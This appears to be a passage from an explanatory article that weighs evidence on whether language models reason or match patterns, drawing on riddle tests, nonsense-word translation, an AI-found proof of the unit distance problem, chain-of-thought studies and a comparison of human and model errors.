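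This result is the strongest evidence for similarity matching among these tests. The altered riddles were easier for people and needed only short answers, so neither added difficulty nor accumulated errors explain it. Another possible explanation is that the model might have treated the question as a misprint of the famous riddle. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is sensible because most questions of this form have one. They reply that the model still failed to check whether this question needs a trick.

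However, the test covers only quick answers, because all nine models ran without extended reasoning and gave a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models also differed considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to most of the altered riddles did not assume a trick, whereas more than a third of each other model's answers still did.

Recall can also depend on direction. Fascendini and colleagues cite Lukas Berglund and colleagues' 2024 study of the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training on "The capital of Zorland is Pell" makes a model more likely to predict "Pell" after "The capital of Zorland is", but doesn't directly make it more likely to predict "Zorland" after a mention of Pell. This suggests that models store facts as one-way associations. It is weaker evidence about how they reason, because people also find it hard to recite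 the alphabet backwards, and because the failure occurs with facts learned in training, not facts stated in the prompt.

### Translating nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced the content words in passages with nonsense words but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ed". They then asked a model to translate the result into ordinary English, a task where retrieving stored text would be little help.

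One passage came from a sports article that ESPN had published the same day, so it could not have been in the training data. These are extracts from Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation:

| Original | Nonsense version | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| with the Dolphins | with the Phlal | with the Eagles |
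| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |
| was underpaid on his old contract | was phrisped on his scybe thwique | was put on waivers |

The numbers must have helped the model, because 88 and 884 are plausible figures for an American football player's season. Where the grammar and numbers allowed several possibilities, the model filled in a detail typical of sports news, even if it was wrong, as with the team.

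A second passage came from a recent Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef with most of the original details. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present these passages as illustrations and plan to report their full results separately, so the examples don't show how often such translations succeed.

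The model could not have produced these translations by exact matching or by retrieving a stored passage. It could have produced them by matching on similarities in grammar and typical situations, and its mistakes look like the result of doing so. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas themselves use the examples to show how much pattern matching can do. The examples are evidence against describing the model as a parrot that repeats sequences of words, because it had to find a meaning for sequences it had never seen.

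### What a new proof rules out

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because a proof has to be correct in detail, whereas a translation can be approximately right. In 2026, AI models solved several famous open problems, including VP ≠ VNP, with proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in May. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Three points can form three such pairs, in an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. Mathematicians had long wanted to know how fast the maximum grows as n increases.

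Nobody had written a solution, so the model could not have retrieved one. Substitution matching can't account for the whole proof either, because it can only return answers that appear in the training data. The proof refutes the claim that a language model can never discover anything new.

A new proof doesn't show how the model found each step. The proof can combine known techniques in a new order, and the model may have recalled each technique because the situation resembled ones where that technique had worked before. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar argument in *Quanta Magazine*. He thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model learns from many examples what the steps of a solution look like, and imitates them until it has assembled a plausible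 result that something else can check.

That account works best for systems that run alongside proof-checking software, which can reject bad attempts. Bubeck indicated to *Quanta Magazine* that the model solved the unit distance problem without such software. It therefore had to avoid mistakes or catch them itself, and at 99 percent reliability per step, a 200-step argument would usually contain an error. Retrieval can explain where the candidate steps came from, but not how the model kept the valid ones and discarded the rest. If the model did this by matching too, it was matching something close to logical validity, which only the wide sense of "pattern matching" would cover.

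The written reasoning can't show how the model found the proof. Instead of the original chain of thought, OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Even an original chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer. *Quanta Magazine* describes a 2025 experiment by Kambhampati's group in which replacing a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal task. In another study, between 30 and 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had little effect on their answers. The proof's correctness doesn't reveal how the model found it either, because the proof would be correct whatever text came before it.

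One proof also doesn't show how often the model fails, since a model can solve a research problem and still make elementary mistakes elsewhere. The proof therefore doesn't invalidate the evidence from altered riddles, which came from other models answering without extended reasoning.

### Whether people match patterns too

Some researchers accept that models match patterns but reply that people do too. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this with short everyday scenes. In one, some soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 433 such problems to 46 language models and collected answers from 142 people, who each saw 55 of the problems.

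People averaged 0.71, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90. Gemma-4-12B made the errors most like people's but scored only 0.61. Its results across problem types had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

Changes that shouldn't matter had large effects on people's answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79 percent correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew. In a second group, the researchers repeated problems that people had got wrong, and people tended to make the same mistakes again and even justify them, which suggests the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. However, some people may have read the problems differently from the researchers, for example by connecting the stew with a stove mentioned later in the story.

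Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models responsible. For each problem, they wrote versions that changed the answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and versions that changed only irrelevant content, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the model's response to each kind of change. Switching off the heads most sensitive to content quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to the abstract relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. They found the same pattern across 15 models.

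Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured it. Many of the problems differ mainly in content, so heads that don't respond to content could predict little about which ones people find hard. But switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off the abstract ones, a finding that doesn't depend on the comparison with people. These models seemed to solve everyday problems largely by responding to their content. The researchers couldn't examine GPT-5.2 this way, and they didn't intervene on DeepSeek-R1.

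They interpret the results through Howard Margolis's theory of human judgement, which is decades older than modern language models. Margolis holds that thinking is a series of patterned responses to cues. On this view, the cue is normally the whole situation, not just the logical form of the problem. Responding to the whole situation usually works because the details often matter in everyday life. It also explains why people who know a rule can fail to apply it. For example, Lupyan found in earlier work that people who can correctly define an even number sometimes judge 798 to be odd.

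Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas add that people overcome these limits with written notation, diagrams and maps. Similarly, in the experiment with Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, both models handled long calculations much better when they could run code.

If Margolis is right, inferring "it doesn't reason" from "it matches patterns" would also rule out most human reasoning. That is a good reply to people who use the phrase as a put-down, but it doesn't show that models and people work the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that similar errors need not come from similar mechanisms, and that a system can have an abstract rule without always applying it. Models also learn from human text, so they could pick up human mistakes without sharing the process that causes them. Studdiford and Lupyan checked that simple word statistics did not explain the resemblance, but a model can learn much more from text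 than those statistics capture.

Melanie Mitchell takes the opposite view, arguing in an interview with Quanta Magazine that AI works through mechanisms unlike those of human thought. The riddle experiment partly supports her, because people and models made opposite mistakes on the same questions. The strongest models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested also resembled people less, avoiding many of the mistakes people made. The researchers suggest that these models match patterns better suited to the task, instead of reasoning more abstractly. But in their experiment, "pattern matching" means being swayed by irrelevant content, and that described the people better than it described GPT-5.2.
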